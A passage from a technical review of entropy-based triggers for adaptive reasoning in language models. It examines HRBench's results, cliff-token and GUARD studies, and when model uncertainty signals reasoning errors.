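The rule counts uncertain tokens, so a longer answer has more chances to trigger it. The percentage clause doesn't correct for this. In an answer of 40 tokens or more, "more than 5%" means at least three tokens, which already meets the three-token clause. A worked solution of any length therefore triggers the rule once it contains three uncertain tokens.

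Suppose each token has a probability q of being above the threshold, independently of the others. In an answer of n tokens, the expected number above it is λ = nq, and the probability of at least three is close to

P(fire) = 1 − e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2)

If q is one in 1,000, a 1,700-token answer, the average for fast mode on MATH500, has λ = 1.7 and sets off the trigger with probability 0.24. With the same per-token confidence, a 12,800-token answer, the average on AIME, has λ = 12.8 and sets it off with probability above 0.999.

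One in 1,000 is also a very cautious guess. In the Qwen3-8B traces of Wang and colleagues, a fifth of the tokens had entropy above 0.672 nats, more than twice the HRBench threshold. At that rate, an answer of only 40 tokens would set off the trigger 99% of the time. Those traces came from an older model, and uncertain tokens probably cluster, so the real rate for Qwen3.5-9B may be quite different. But it would have to be hundreds of times lower before a 12,800-token answer had a good chance of not setting off the trigger.

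The published token counts suggest that the trigger fired nearly everywhere, not just on AIME. Subtracting the fast-mode tokens from the trigger's total gives the tokens used for re-thinking. The last column below divides these by the tokens used when the model always thinks. This ratio is an inference from average lengths, not a firing rate that Ning and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Fast-mode tokens | P(fire) if q = 1/1,000 | Re-thinking tokens as a share of always thinking |
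|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 1,700 | 0.24 | 103% |
| GPQA Diamond | 3,100 | 0.60 | 96% |
| Codeforces | 4,800 | 0.86 | 103% |
| LiveCodeBench | 5,000 | 0.88 | 98% |
| AIME 2025 | 12,800 | above 0.999 | 86% |

A share can exceed 100% because two runs on the same question may differ in length. The share of questions on which the trigger fired could be somewhat lower than the share of tokens, since the other questions were probably easy and would have had short traces. Still, the fast mode got 86.8% right on MATH500, and the entropy trigger seems to have sent almost all of that work back to be redone. The keyword trigger was more selective there, with a share of 67%.

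A designer could drop the three-token clause, so that a 12,800-token answer would need 641 uncertain tokens instead of three to trigger re-thinking. But at the rate Wang and colleagues found, a fifth of all tokens would be above the threshold, so the designer would have to raise that too. HRBench therefore tests only one setting of an entropy trigger, which is poorly suited to long answers.

### The diagnosis by Ning and colleagues

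Ning and colleagues discuss AIME as an example of how the entropy mechanism fails when the model's first answer is confident but wrong. The model made a second attempt at all 30 problems, which added tokens without correcting the basic error in its reasoning. They conclude that the trigger fires too late, after the model has committed to a wrong approach.

Part of this doesn't fit the scores well. If the first pass reproduced the fast-mode baseline, it contained 14 wrong answers, and the trigger fired on all of them, so it didn't miss any confident errors. But it also fired on all 16 right answers, so it gave no information about which answers were wrong. Of its 30 alarms, 14 (47%) were justified, the same as the share of wrong answers in the set.

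The model may still have been confident at the wrong step, and the trigger may have fired at other tokens where only the wording was uncertain. A count over the whole answer can't distinguish this from the trigger firing at the error, so the result doesn't show whether entropy is high where the reasoning fails.

The second attempts raised the number of right answers from 16 to 19, so they corrected at least three errors, and more if they also made some right answers wrong. But 11 problems were still wrong at the end, which supports Ning and colleagues' point that re-thinking often failed. A trigger that better distinguished right answers from wrong ones would have helped less with those errors than with the wasted tokens. A perfect trigger would keep all 16 right answers and re-think only the other 14. Always thinking solved 21 problems, at least five of which must be among those 14, so a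 perfect trigger would score at least 21 out of 30 if the second pass performed as well as always thinking. It would also use no tokens re-thinking the 16 problems that were already right, which are more than half of the set.

Under the two-pass rule, the program checks entropy only after the model has finished its fast answer, but this delay doesn't explain the failures. The second pass starts from the question alone, so the first attempt can't influence it. If the model repeats a mistake, the cause is its own tendency to make that mistake, not the timing of the trigger.

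### Did the model start again or continue?

The main text of HRBench describes the model keeping its partial trace after the switch and continuing in thinking mode. The appendix, in several places, describes discarding the answer and generating a new one. The diagnosis makes more sense if the model continues its trace, but the detailed instructions describe starting over. Ning and colleagues have released their code, which is a better guide than either passage for reproducing the numbers.

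The scores don't settle the matter. HRBench uses greedy decoding for every method except one that needs varied samples, and the trigger uses the same prompt as the always-thinking baseline. A fresh second pass should therefore repeat the baseline's text word for word. The trigger fired on all 30 problems, so it should have solved the same 21 as the baseline, but it solved 19. Its token count should have been 35,900 (12,800 + 23,100), but it was 32,700.

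A continuation from partial text could produce both gaps, but so could numerical noise, because greedy decoding can produce different outputs from the same prompt. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, trace the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order changes with the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the number of prompts handled at once. These tiny differences can change which token ranks first when two are almost tied. In one of their examples, a model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another. Greedy decoding picked a different word each time, and the two texts diverged from there.

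*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran a single prompt through Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding, first alone and then in batches of various sizes. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output diverged from the original early, at token 58. The outputs from the other batches matched the original exactly, so the experiment shows that divergence is possible but not how common it is.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by running four models under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. On AIME 2024, in the common 16-bit format BF16, the standard deviation of scores was 9.15 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and 4.60 for an 8-billion-parameter one. The gap between the trigger and always thinking is 6.7 points. The length of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens on a typical problem. If problems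 vary independently, the standard deviation is about 1,700 tokens for the mean of 30 problems and 2,400 for the difference between two such means, so a shortfall of 3,200 tokens is not unusual. Yuan and colleagues used different models and a different year's problems from Ning and colleagues, so these figures are only a rough guide. But the variation is large enough that neither gap is good evidence of which procedure Ning and colleagues ran.

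HRBench limits every method to 32,768 output tokens, and this limit most likely applies to each pass of the trigger separately. The trigger's average on AIME is close to the limit, so if the limit covered both passes together, nearly every problem must have reached it. A trace that stops mid-argument usually has no final answer, so nineteen right answers would then be hard to explain. Another method in the comparison, which samples up to eight answers and looks for agreement, averaged 131,700 tokens per AIME problem, so the limit must apply to each of its answers separately.

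### The gain on programming problems

The entropy trigger did much better on code. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.5-9B scored 43.1% with the trigger, 35.9% in fast mode and 21.6% when always thinking. On Codeforces, it scored 32.2% with the trigger, 32.8% in fast mode and 23.5% when always thinking. Ning and colleagues attribute the results on code to the method trying first and checking afterwards, and they say speculative methods gain the most accuracy on code.

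LiveCodeBench also accounts for most of the trigger's advantage overall. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the trigger scored 55.8%, always thinking 50.9%, fast mode 52.4% and the prompt-guided method 57.6%. Of the 4.9 points between the trigger and always thinking, 4.3 come from LiveCodeBench. (The averages printed in HRBench are all ten points lower than the scores they summarise. This looks like a slip, and it doesn't affect the differences.)

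The size of the LiveCodeBench gain is strange, however. If the program discards the fast answer whenever the trigger fires, each right answer is either a fast answer that it kept or the product of the second pass. Thinking mode gets only 21.6% of the problems right, so the other 21.5% must be fast answers on problems where the trigger did not fire. But re-thinking used 98% as many tokens as always thinking. For both to be true, the problems where the trigger did not fire, at least a fifth of the total, would have needed only about 1,400 tokens each in thinking mode, against an average of 16,100. Thinking mode must also have got them wrong despite the short traces.

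Noise is unlikely to explain this gap of more than 20 points. On the easy part of LiveCodeBench, Yuan and colleagues found standard deviations of 1.67 and 2.31 points for their two reasoning models. The program may have fallen back on the fast answer when the second pass ended without usable code, or the model may have continued from its partial trace after all. These are guesses, but either would explain a score above both baselines even if the trigger was no better than chance at choosing which answers to rethink.

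The always-thinking baseline is surprisingly weak. In HRBench, Qwen3.5-9B in thinking mode scores 21.6% on LiveCodeBench and 54.5% on GPQA Diamond. The developers' model card, reproduced on Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5-9B* page, reports 65.6% on version 6 of LiveCodeBench and 81.7% on GPQA Diamond. The LiveCodeBench problems may differ between the two sources, but GPQA Diamond is a fixed set.

The settings probably explain part of the difference. The model card recommends sampling at a temperature of 0.6 for precise coding tasks and 1.0 for most other uses, whereas HRBench uses greedy decoding. It also suggests a penalty on repeated tokens to reduce endless repetition. For competition problems in mathematics and programming, it recommends a limit of 81,920 tokens, two and a half times the limit in HRBench. A model that loops or reaches the token limit in thinking mode loses points it would keep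 in fast mode, where its answers are shorter. This would also explain why fast mode beats thinking mode on three of the five benchmarks.

So the trigger's 21.5-point gain over always thinking is mostly due to the token limit, which lowered the always-thinking score. Compared with fast mode, the trigger gained 7.2 points on LiveCodeBench, using about four times as many tokens, and lost 0.6 points on Codeforces. The limit also weakens the conclusion about AIME. With an average of 23,100 tokens and a limit of 32,768, some of the thinking traces were probably cut off, and a second attempt that runs out of tokens fails to correct an error even if its reasoning was on the right track.

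### Other model sizes

Ning and colleagues found that speculative methods used more tokens than always thinking at every model size, from 2 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, not just on Qwen3.5-9B. Routing used 13% fewer tokens than always thinking at 9 billion parameters, 45% fewer at 36 billion and 17% fewer at 1.1 trillion. The prompt-guided method used 39% fewer at 36 billion and 17% fewer at 1.1 trillion, but on the 2-billion-parameter model it used 29,200 tokens per problem, compared with 26,600 for always thinking.

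For Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over the five benchmarks, a two-pass trigger uses as much compute as always thinking when it fires on about 66% of the work. The triggers consistently used more compute than always thinking, which suggests that they fired too readily on the other models as well. This is unsurprising given the even lower thresholds for gpt-oss and Seed-OSS.

No method was the most accurate at every model size. Routing was usually the least accurate, but it was competitive on the largest model, where it reached 77.8%. Ning and colleagues conclude that the choice of method should depend on model size as well as the task.

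### Training the model to switch

Ning and colleagues also tried to improve the switching by training Qwen3.5-9B on mathematics problems in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates the shortest correct response that the speculative procedure produced. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses and trains the model to prefer the efficient correct one. The rejected responses included cases where the trigger had fired unnecessarily and cases where it had failed to fire on a wrong answer, so this method aimed directly at discrimination. The third, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries each problem eight times and learns from the attempts that earn above-average rewards. A wrong answer earns zero, and a correct one of t tokens earns

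R = 1 + 0.5 × max(0, 1 − t / t_ref)

where t_ref is the number of tokens used by always thinking. A correct answer at half that length earns 1.25.

On AIME 2025, the speculative method scored 63.3% both before and after each kind of training. Its token use fell from 32,700 to 28,100 with supervised fine-tuning, 26,500 with DPO and 25,200 with GRPO, but always thinking used only 23,100. On LiveCodeBench, the speculative method lost most of its lead over fast mode after training, scoring between 36.5% and 37.7%. Ning and colleagues interpret the results across all methods as showing that training mainly teaches a model when to skip unnecessary reasoning and does little to improve the reasoning itself.

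Training did not change any of the three methods' AIME scores, so the entropy trigger's constant 63.3% does not prove that training cannot fix it. The prompt-guided method scored 80.0% before training and after all three kinds of training, and the router scored 73.3% all four times. Greedy scores can vary a lot between runs of even the same model, so such exact agreement across nine retrained versions is odd. The training data may have been too easy to help with AIME, or the models may have learned only to write less, and neither explanation involves entropy.

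## Does entropy rise where the reasoning goes wrong?

HRBench left open whether entropy is high at the error itself. Testing this requires locating the errors without using entropy. *Cliff Tokens* locates them by resampling, and reports that in some models nearly half of the tokens where the chance of success collapses were predicted with near certainty. Zhu and colleagues, who built GUARD, had another model label the errors and found that entropy spikes where the reasoning first goes wrong. These results conflict less than they seem to, because most of the near-certain cases must be measurement noise. Entropy tends to be higher around errors, but it is also high in so many harmless places that a single high reading is weak evidence of a mistake.

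### How to find a cliff token

In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko and colleagues had each model write one solution per problem. At every token position they then had the model continue 64 times from that prefix, and took the share of right answers as the success probability. A cliff token is one at which this probability falls by more than sampling noise would explain. If s is the estimate before the token and s′ the estimate after it, the condition is

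s − s′ > 0.1 + 1.645 × √( s(1 − s)/64 + s′(1 − s′)/64 )

The square root is the standard error of the difference, and 1.645 is the multiplier for a one-sided test at 95% confidence. A drop must be at least 0.18 to qualify, and about 0.24 when the success probability is near one half, where estimates are noisiest.

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the sum of the distinct prime divisors of A, where A is the sum of the divisors of 500. It correctly found A = 1,092 but factorised it as 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13, writing a 7 in place of the 3. Adding the distinct primes then gave 22 instead of 25. The model could still reach the right answer until it wrote the wrong 7, after which most continuations failed.

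A cliff token is not always a mistake. In one Qwen3-4B solution to an AIME problem, the success probability fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. The arithmetic slip, a wrong value of 443, was at neither token. The model then wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic, and the probability rose to 0.80. Of the 358 traces with at least one cliff token, 32.4% still ended in the right answer.

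Ko and colleagues tested seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 100 grade-school problems from GSM1K, 100 problems from MATH500 and the 30 problems of AIME 2025. They found 709 cliff tokens in 1,610 traces. The Qwen3 models ran in fast mode, so their traces are a reasonable stand-in for the first pass of speculative re-thinking. The resampling took about 4,000 GPU hours, which is too much compute for a trigger.

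### How many cliffs would a trigger catch?

Ko and colleagues sort cliff tokens into three types:

- A deterministic cliff is the model's top choice at an entropy below 0.0561 nats, which means that the model gave it a probability above 0.99.
- An uncertain cliff is the top choice at a higher entropy.
- A sampled-off cliff is a less likely token that the sampler happened to draw at a higher entropy.

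The table gives the share of each type and shows what a trigger set at 0.0561 nats would do. "Tokens flagged" is the share of all tokens at or above that threshold. Lift is the share of cliffs flagged divided by the share of tokens flagged, so a random trigger would have a lift of 1.

| Model | Cliffs | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off | Tokens flagged | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
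| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 47.9% | 34.4% | 17.7% | 30.9% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72 | 44.4% | 36.1% | 19.4% | 26.1% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 124 | 29.8% | 41.9% | 28.2% | 35.7% | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 127 | 22.0% | 25.2% | 52.8% | 33.1% | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 | 16.8% | 25.3% | 54.7% | 26.4% | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 111 | 9.0% | 28.8% | 62.2% | 25.6% | 3.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 84 | 45.2% | 29.8% | 21.4% | 22.4% | 2.3 |

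(Two rows fall short of 100% because six cliffs were unlikely tokens drawn at low entropy, which fit none of the three types.)

On Qwen3-8B, the trigger would flag 30.9% of all tokens and catch 52.1% of the cliffs, a lift of about 1.7. It would miss the other 46 cliffs. A higher threshold doesn't help much. At 0.325 nats, close to the 0.30 that Ning and colleagues used for Qwen3.5, the trigger would flag 21.6% of tokens and catch 43.7% of cliffs.

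The deterministic share also grows with model size, from 29.8% to 47.9% in the Qwen3 family and from 9.0% to 22.0% in the Llama family. Ko and colleagues conclude that scaling up a model shifts its errors from unlucky sampling to near-certain choices. If so, entropy triggers would become less useful as models get larger.

### Why the near-certain cliffs are mostly noise

There is a problem with this reading, which is that a near-certain token can't lower the success probability by much. Before the model writes the next token, its success probability is an average over all the tokens it might write. Suppose the token it goes on to write has probability p, and let r be the average success probability after the alternatives. Then

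s = p s′ + (1 − p) r

s − s′ = (1 − p)(r − s′) ≤ 1 − p

When p is above 0.99, the drop is less than 0.01, but a cliff requires a drop of at least 0.18. More than 99% of continuations from the earlier prefix begin with that same token, so both batches of 64 estimate nearly the same quantity. For the Qwen3 models, the true drop is zero. Their sampling settings keep only the most likely tokens that together make up 80% of the probability, so a token with a probability above 0.8 is the only one that can be sampled.

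The measured drops at deterministic cliffs must therefore come almost entirely from chance differences between batches. A real gap could arise if the software tokenized the text differently when it restarted from a prefix, but that wouldn't be a failure of reasoning. Where the true success probability stays at one half, the test flags only roughly three tokens in a thousand by chance, but a trace has hundreds of tokens.

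The bound also rules out some of the uncertain cliffs. When entropy is below 0.325 nats, the top choice has a probability above 0.9, so its true drop is less than 0.1. Top choices below that entropy make up 56% of the cliffs in Qwen3-8B, 25% in Llama-3.1-8B and 14% in Llama-3.2-1B.

A follow-up experiment fits this explanation. Ko and colleagues sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff token in each trace. In Qwen3-8B's wrong traces, the success probability differed between the two points by 0.11 to 0.15 on average, depending on the benchmark, less than the smallest drop that counts as a cliff. In its right traces, the difference was between −0.01 and 0.05. Llama-3.1-8B has a smaller share of deterministic cliffs, and the differences in its wrong traces were much larger, at 0.27 and 0.37.

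Ko and colleagues also report that at 44 of Qwen3-8B's 46 deterministic cliffs, the smaller Qwen3-0.6B has the same top choice. They see this as a bias shared within the family. But two related models will agree on most near-certain tokens, such as word endings, whether or not anything went wrong. The growth with model size may also have an ordinary explanation. The success probability can drop by chance only if it starts well above zero, and in 52.5% of Llama-3.2-1B's wrong traces it never reached even 0.18. Larger models' success probabilities are more often high enough for these false alarms to occur.

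This strengthens the case for entropy triggers in one respect. A real collapse at a top-choice token always comes with noticeable entropy, so a trigger at 0.325 nats would catch nearly all of Qwen3-8B's genuine cliffs rather than 43.7%. In the AIME example, if the estimates are accurate, the token that cut the chance of success from 0.69 to 0.34 had a probability of at most (1 − 0.69)/(1 − 0.34), or 0.47.

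The trigger would still raise many false alarms. At most 42 of Qwen3-8B's 96 cliffs can be true drops of more than 0.1. If the model's 230 traces averaged 1,000 tokens, the trigger would flag about 50,000 tokens to catch those 42 drops, or more than 1,000 tokens for each.

### Confident errors without a cliff

The same arithmetic shows why resampling can't find confident errors. If Qwen3-8B is about to answer WALK with a probability of 0.99, its probability of answering DRIVE is already about 0.01, and writing WALK hardly changes it. The probability of DRIVE may have dropped earlier at an uncertain token, fallen gradually over many tokens, or been low from the start. Ko and colleagues saw the last pattern in all 30 of Llama-3.2-1B's AIME traces, where the success probability stayed below 0.05 throughout and no cliff appeared.

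Another way to look for confident errors is to compare a model with a stronger one. In the blog post *Beyond the Fork*, Cui (2025) compared Qwen2.5-3B with the stronger Qwen3-8B on more than 300,000 tokens that the smaller model wrote for the hardest MATH500 problems. Cui calls a token a "silent error" if the small model was nearly certain at that position but the large model's probabilities were very different. Cui found a dense cluster of these tokens, and they were more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

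Many of them are harmless, though. The worst-scoring tokens include pieces of mathematical formatting, where the two models probably just format differently. Others, such as "To" and "First", begin a line of reasoning, and Cui interprets these as premature commitments to an approach. But the ranking divides the disagreement by the small model's entropy, so near-certain tokens tend to score worse even when the disagreement is modest. The result makes it plausible that some confident tokens are bad choices, but it doesn't show how many.

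### Entropy in wrong paragraphs

Zhu and colleagues studied a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on problems from the AMC and AIME competitions. They split each trace at its blank lines and had Gemini 3 Pro judge whether each paragraph was valid, with human checks. A paragraph was invalid if it introduced an error that kept the model from the right answer. They then averaged the token entropy over each paragraph.

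They report a sharp spike in entropy where a valid paragraph gives way to an invalid one, but their published numbers compare all invalid paragraphs, with a mean entropy of 1.090 nats, to all valid ones, with a mean of 0.391. Because this includes invalid paragraphs after the first, part of the difference may reflect confusion that follows an error. That can't explain all of it, since 43.5% of the traces had exactly one invalid paragraph. A mean of 1.090 nats is very high, close to the 1.099 that would result from choosing evenly among three options at every token.

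Two studies that measured entropy at known decision points also found it higher for errors. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) tested four models on seven tasks that require long chains of reasoning. At the positions where typical errors occur, wrong predictions had higher average entropy than right ones in all four models, which suggests that the right continuation was still in competition.

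*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) covers 16 models giving short factual answers. The entropy of the first token helped predict whether the answer was wrong, with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.85. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Later tokens mostly complete the answer that the first one selected. If a model asked for the capital of Australia begins with "Syd", the next token is almost certainly "ney". Entropy is low at that second token, so a trigger that checks only there would miss the error, even though entropy may have been high one token earlier.

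Over whole answers, the association between entropy and error is fairly strong. In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled 20 answers to each MATH500 question from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Across the 463 questions with both right and wrong answers, mean entropy was on average 112% higher in the wrong answers, and it was higher in them on 88% of the questions. *ERR+* (2026) describes how, in several reasoning models, the running average of entropy falls in right traces and stays higher in wrong ones.

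Neither result shows where the error is. Ding and colleagues note that the signal can peak after an unstable choice has already influenced later steps, so their method looks back a few tokens from the peak for the steepest rise. They also found that wrong answers had lower entropy on questions the model rarely got right, which made the signal weakest on those questions.

*Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026) compares traces of models reasoning about images, with and without made-up content. The traces with made-up content had more frequent entropy spikes, but their longest stretches of low entropy were also longer. Trace length could explain some of the difference in low-entropy stretches, since a longer trace has more room for a long one. An entropy trigger may well fire somewhere in such a trace but miss the stretch where the model confidently describes something that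 isn't in the image.

### Why the two kinds of evidence differ

Much of the conflict between cliff tokens and GUARD's entropy spike disappears with the noisy cliffs. What remains has a few likely sources.

A paragraph's average entropy doesn't show the entropy at the wrong step. Suppose a paragraph has 50 tokens, of which 15 have an entropy of 2 nats and the other 35, including a wrong number, are close to zero. Its mean is about 0.6, well above the average of 0.391 for valid paragraphs, even though the model gave the wrong number a high probability.

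The two methods also define an error differently. A judge looks for the first false step in the text, while resampling finds the place where the chance of success falls. Suppose a model hesitates over which formula to use, picks the wrong one, and calculates with complete confidence. Resampling would mark the choice of formula, but a judge might mark the calculation, particularly if the text only implies the formula. Gemini may also have found mistakes more easily in muddled paragraphs than in fluent ones, which would raise the average entropy of the paragraphs it labelled invalid.

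The models also differed. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved only 20% of AIME 2024 without GUARD, so many of these problems were too hard for it, and a model in that position probably has high entropy for long stretches. Qwen3-8B is larger and was mostly answering easier questions. Averages from the small model may be a poor guide to how entropy behaves when a stronger model makes an isolated mistake. Ko and colleagues have released their traces and success probabilities, so someone could have a judge label the same traces and compare the two methods directly.

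### What else raises entropy

Even right answers contain very uncertain tokens. In Ding and colleagues' samples, the highest entropy in an answer averaged 3.1 nats for right answers and 3.8 for wrong ones. PREGU's threshold of 3.0 bits is 2.1 nats, so it would probably fire on most of this model's right answers. Peak entropy also predicted correctness less well than mean entropy, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.75, which counts against any trigger that acts on a single high reading.

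Some of this entropy comes only from word choice. If "so", "thus", "hence" and "therefore" are equally likely, the token entropy is the same as for four equally likely answers to the problem, but the argument continues the same way whichever word the model picks.

Other uncertain tokens do affect where the reasoning goes. Wang and colleagues call them forking tokens and tested their role by changing the sampling temperature. Temperature flattens or sharpens a distribution by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 2, a split of 0.9 to 0.1 becomes 0.75 to 0.25. They used one temperature for Qwen3-8B's tokens with entropy above 0.672 nats and another for the rest, and measured the model's scores on AIME.

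Lowering the temperature at the forking tokens hurt much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it moderately at the forking tokens improved the scores, while raising it at the other tokens could turn the output into nonsense. So high entropy at a fork is often useful, because it lets the model explore different approaches. Forks are also where a model can go wrong, since the success probability can't change much at a near-certain token, but at most forks it doesn't go wrong. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) compares one right and one wrong answer, and in both the high-entropy tokens tend to fall at decision points. This is only one pair of examples, but it is what one would expect if entropy marks decisions, whether good or bad.

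Hesitation is a third cause of high entropy. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, looked at the top 5% of tokens by entropy in each MATH-500 trace from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. To exclude isolated spikes, they kept only the places where most tokens in a window of five qualified. The most frequent words in those places included "maybe", "perhaps", "seems", "wait", "check" and "hold".

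These words often introduce a check of work that is already right. Jiang and colleagues cut each trace into segments at its high-entropy points, dropped the last segment, and had the model answer from the rest. This saved 26.8% of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.6%. Dropping the last four segments saved 67.4% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. On problems the model can usually solve, high entropy late in a trace therefore mostly means that the model is rechecking its answer. A trigger that responds with more thinking would lengthen the part of the trace that contributes least to accuracy.

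Average entropy is also a weak signal of where reasoning goes wrong. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, sorted 45.9 million tokens from three reasoning models by entropy. The lowest 60% contributed almost nothing to the total entropy, and most of the largest contributors were transition words such as "wait" and "but". The researchers conclude that the average entropy of a passage roughly reflects how many transition words it contains.

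In one of Guan and colleagues' examples, a model solves a geometry problem correctly, then makes a small calculation error while checking its answer. The check now contradicts the problem, and the model writes "Wait" repeatedly without resolving the contradiction. Entropy does rise after the error, but the model's original answer was already right. As a remedy, they propose a program that ends the reasoning and has the model answer, rather than re-think, when the average entropy of the recent text climbs far enough above the average for the whole trace.

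## When does a model commit to an approach, and what counts as too late?

The HRBench paper concludes that its trigger fires too late, after the model has committed to a wrong approach. "Too late" could mean after the model writes the wrong token, after the point from which new continuations rarely recover, or after the model finishes its answer. These moments can be thousands of tokens apart. A model has committed to an approach or an answer when nearly all continuations from the prefix keep to it. That can happen before any token is visibly wrong, or some time after a mistake that the model could still have corrected.

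### Which triggers are late, and for what

Suppose the wrong token is at position w, the trigger fires after token f, and the program then deletes the last r tokens. The wrong token stays in the prefix if

w ≤ f − r

*MixReasoning* deletes 16 tokens when it fires, so it removes an error at token 500 if it fires by token 515, but not later. Likewise, if the rollback doesn't reach the token at which the model committed to an approach, the new text will most likely end the same way as the old.

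| When the program checks entropy | Late for the wrong token? | Late for commitment? | Late for the whole answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At each token, before picking it | No, if that token is uncertain | Only if the model committed earlier | No |
| Over a window of recent tokens | Usually, by several tokens | Yes, if the model commits within those tokens | No |
| At paragraph openings | Yes, unless the error opens the paragraph | Yes, if the model commits inside a paragraph | No |
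| After the complete answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A check on each token can come early enough because the program has the probabilities before it picks the token. A later check can still work if the program rolls back, as in Entropy-Gated Branching. The two-pass rule in the HRBench appendix checks the latest of the three, but this only wastes tokens because the second attempt starts afresh.

### Why the steps after a wrong premise look confident

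Token entropy depends on the prefix, including any mistakes in it. Zhu and colleagues illustrate GUARD with a puzzle that shows this effect. A farmer has 100 kg of potatoes that are 99% water, and the potatoes dry until they are 98% water. How much do they weigh now?

The dry matter weighs 1 kg before and after. At 98% water, it makes up 2% of the total, so the potatoes now weigh 1/0.02 = 50 kg. It is easy to answer 99 kg instead, by treating the one-percentage-point drop in water content as a loss of 1% of the original 100 kg.

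Suppose, for illustration, that a model starts by subtracting 1% with probability 0.9 and by working out the dry matter with probability 0.1. The entropy of that choice is 0.325 nats. If the model subtracts, it soon writes "100 − 1 =", and the next token is "99" with probability 0.999, which gives an entropy of about 0.008 nats. The high probability is justified at this token, since 100 − 1 is 99. The mistake is the earlier choice to subtract, and the entropy of later tokens is conditional on that choice.

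The chain rule for entropy expresses this in general. If A is the choice of approach and S is the text that follows, then

H(A, S) = H(A) + H(S | A)

Uncertainty about the approach raises entropy only at the token where the model chooses, because every later token is conditional on A. If the potato answer has 39 more tokens at 0.008 nats each, its mean entropy is 0.016 nats per token. A trigger set at 0.3 nats could fire at the choice of approach but at no later token. If the model had assigned probability 0.99 to starting with subtraction, the highest entropy at any token in the answer would have been 0.056 nats.

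*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example. A seller makes a 10% profit on a book at 27.50, and the model has to find the profit or loss at 25.75. The book cost 25.00, so the answer is a 3% profit. Llama-3.2-3B worked out the cost correctly, but then wrote "Now, we can calculate the loss" and answered "3% loss". Resampling showed that the word "loss" moved most of the probability from "3% profit" to "3% loss".

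Entropy can rise after a wrong premise if later text reveals a contradiction. If the model checks its potato answer, it will find that 1 kg of dry matter in 99 kg is about 1%, not 2%, and entropy may well rise at that point. This fits the finding that wrong traces have higher entropy on average, but it also means that a trigger may fire on the failed check, long after the choice that caused the error.

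### How averaging delays a trigger

An average over recent tokens needs several high readings before it passes a threshold. Suppose ordinary tokens have an entropy of 0.05 nats, uncertain ones have 1.0, and the trigger fires when the mean over W tokens exceeds 0.3. With m uncertain tokens in the window, the condition is

(1.0m + 0.05(W − m)) / W > 0.3, or m > 0.263W

The last column of the table assumes that every third token is uncertain, starting with the first.

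| Window size | Uncertain tokens needed | Tokens written before it fires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 7 |
| 16 | 5 | 13 |
| 32 | 9 | 25 |

A delay of 25 tokens is short compared with a trace of several thousand, and a modest rollback goes back far enough to undo it. *MixReasoning* deletes as many tokens as it averages over, so it always removes the uncertain tokens that triggered it. A single uncertain choice followed by confident text, as in the potato example, is a bigger problem because an eight-token window then never triggers.

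Any detector that accumulates evidence has to trade delay against false alarms. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard one, CUSUM, to detect when a model has become confident and can stop thinking. At each step, the program adds to a running sum the logarithm of how many times more likely the current reading is under "confident" than under "uncertain", and resets the sum to zero if it turns negative. It stops the trace when the sum reaches a threshold h. The average time to a false alarm is at least eʰ steps, while the delay grows roughly in proportion to h. Reducing false alarms from one per 100 steps to one per 10,000 therefore about doubles the delay.

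### Errors tend to begin early

Zhu and colleagues also looked at where errors begin in the traces of their 1.5-billion-parameter model, defining an error onset as an invalid paragraph that follows a valid one. More than 85% of onsets fell within the first 30% of the trace. The model then wrote many more paragraphs that were coherent in themselves but built on the mistake.

The percentage depends partly on how long wrong traces are, because the more the model writes after an error, the earlier the error appears. An error in the fourth paragraph is 29% of the way through a 14-paragraph trace, the median length for wrong traces, but 44% of the way through a nine-paragraph trace, the median for correct ones. Still, most of a typical wrong trace comes after its first error, so a program that checks only the finished answer lets the model generate a lot of useless text.

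The group's labels are consistent with later steps following from the wrong premise. The judge assessed each paragraph in light of the earlier ones, and many traces had only one invalid paragraph. In those traces, the judge presumably labeled the text built on the error as valid. That text's entropy would then count toward the low average for valid paragraphs rather than the high average for invalid ones.

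A model can commit to an approach before an error becomes visible. Zhu and colleagues sampled new continuations from the last valid paragraph before each error's onset. They count a failure as recoverable if at least one continuation reached the right answer. In their chart, 21.4% of the cases were recoverable, 52.0% never reached the right answer, and 26.5% were always correct. So even when sampling restarted before the first visible error, none of the continuations they drew recovered about seven in ten failures. Some of these problems may have been too hard for the model, in which case an earlier trigger would not have helped.

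### Early signals of failure

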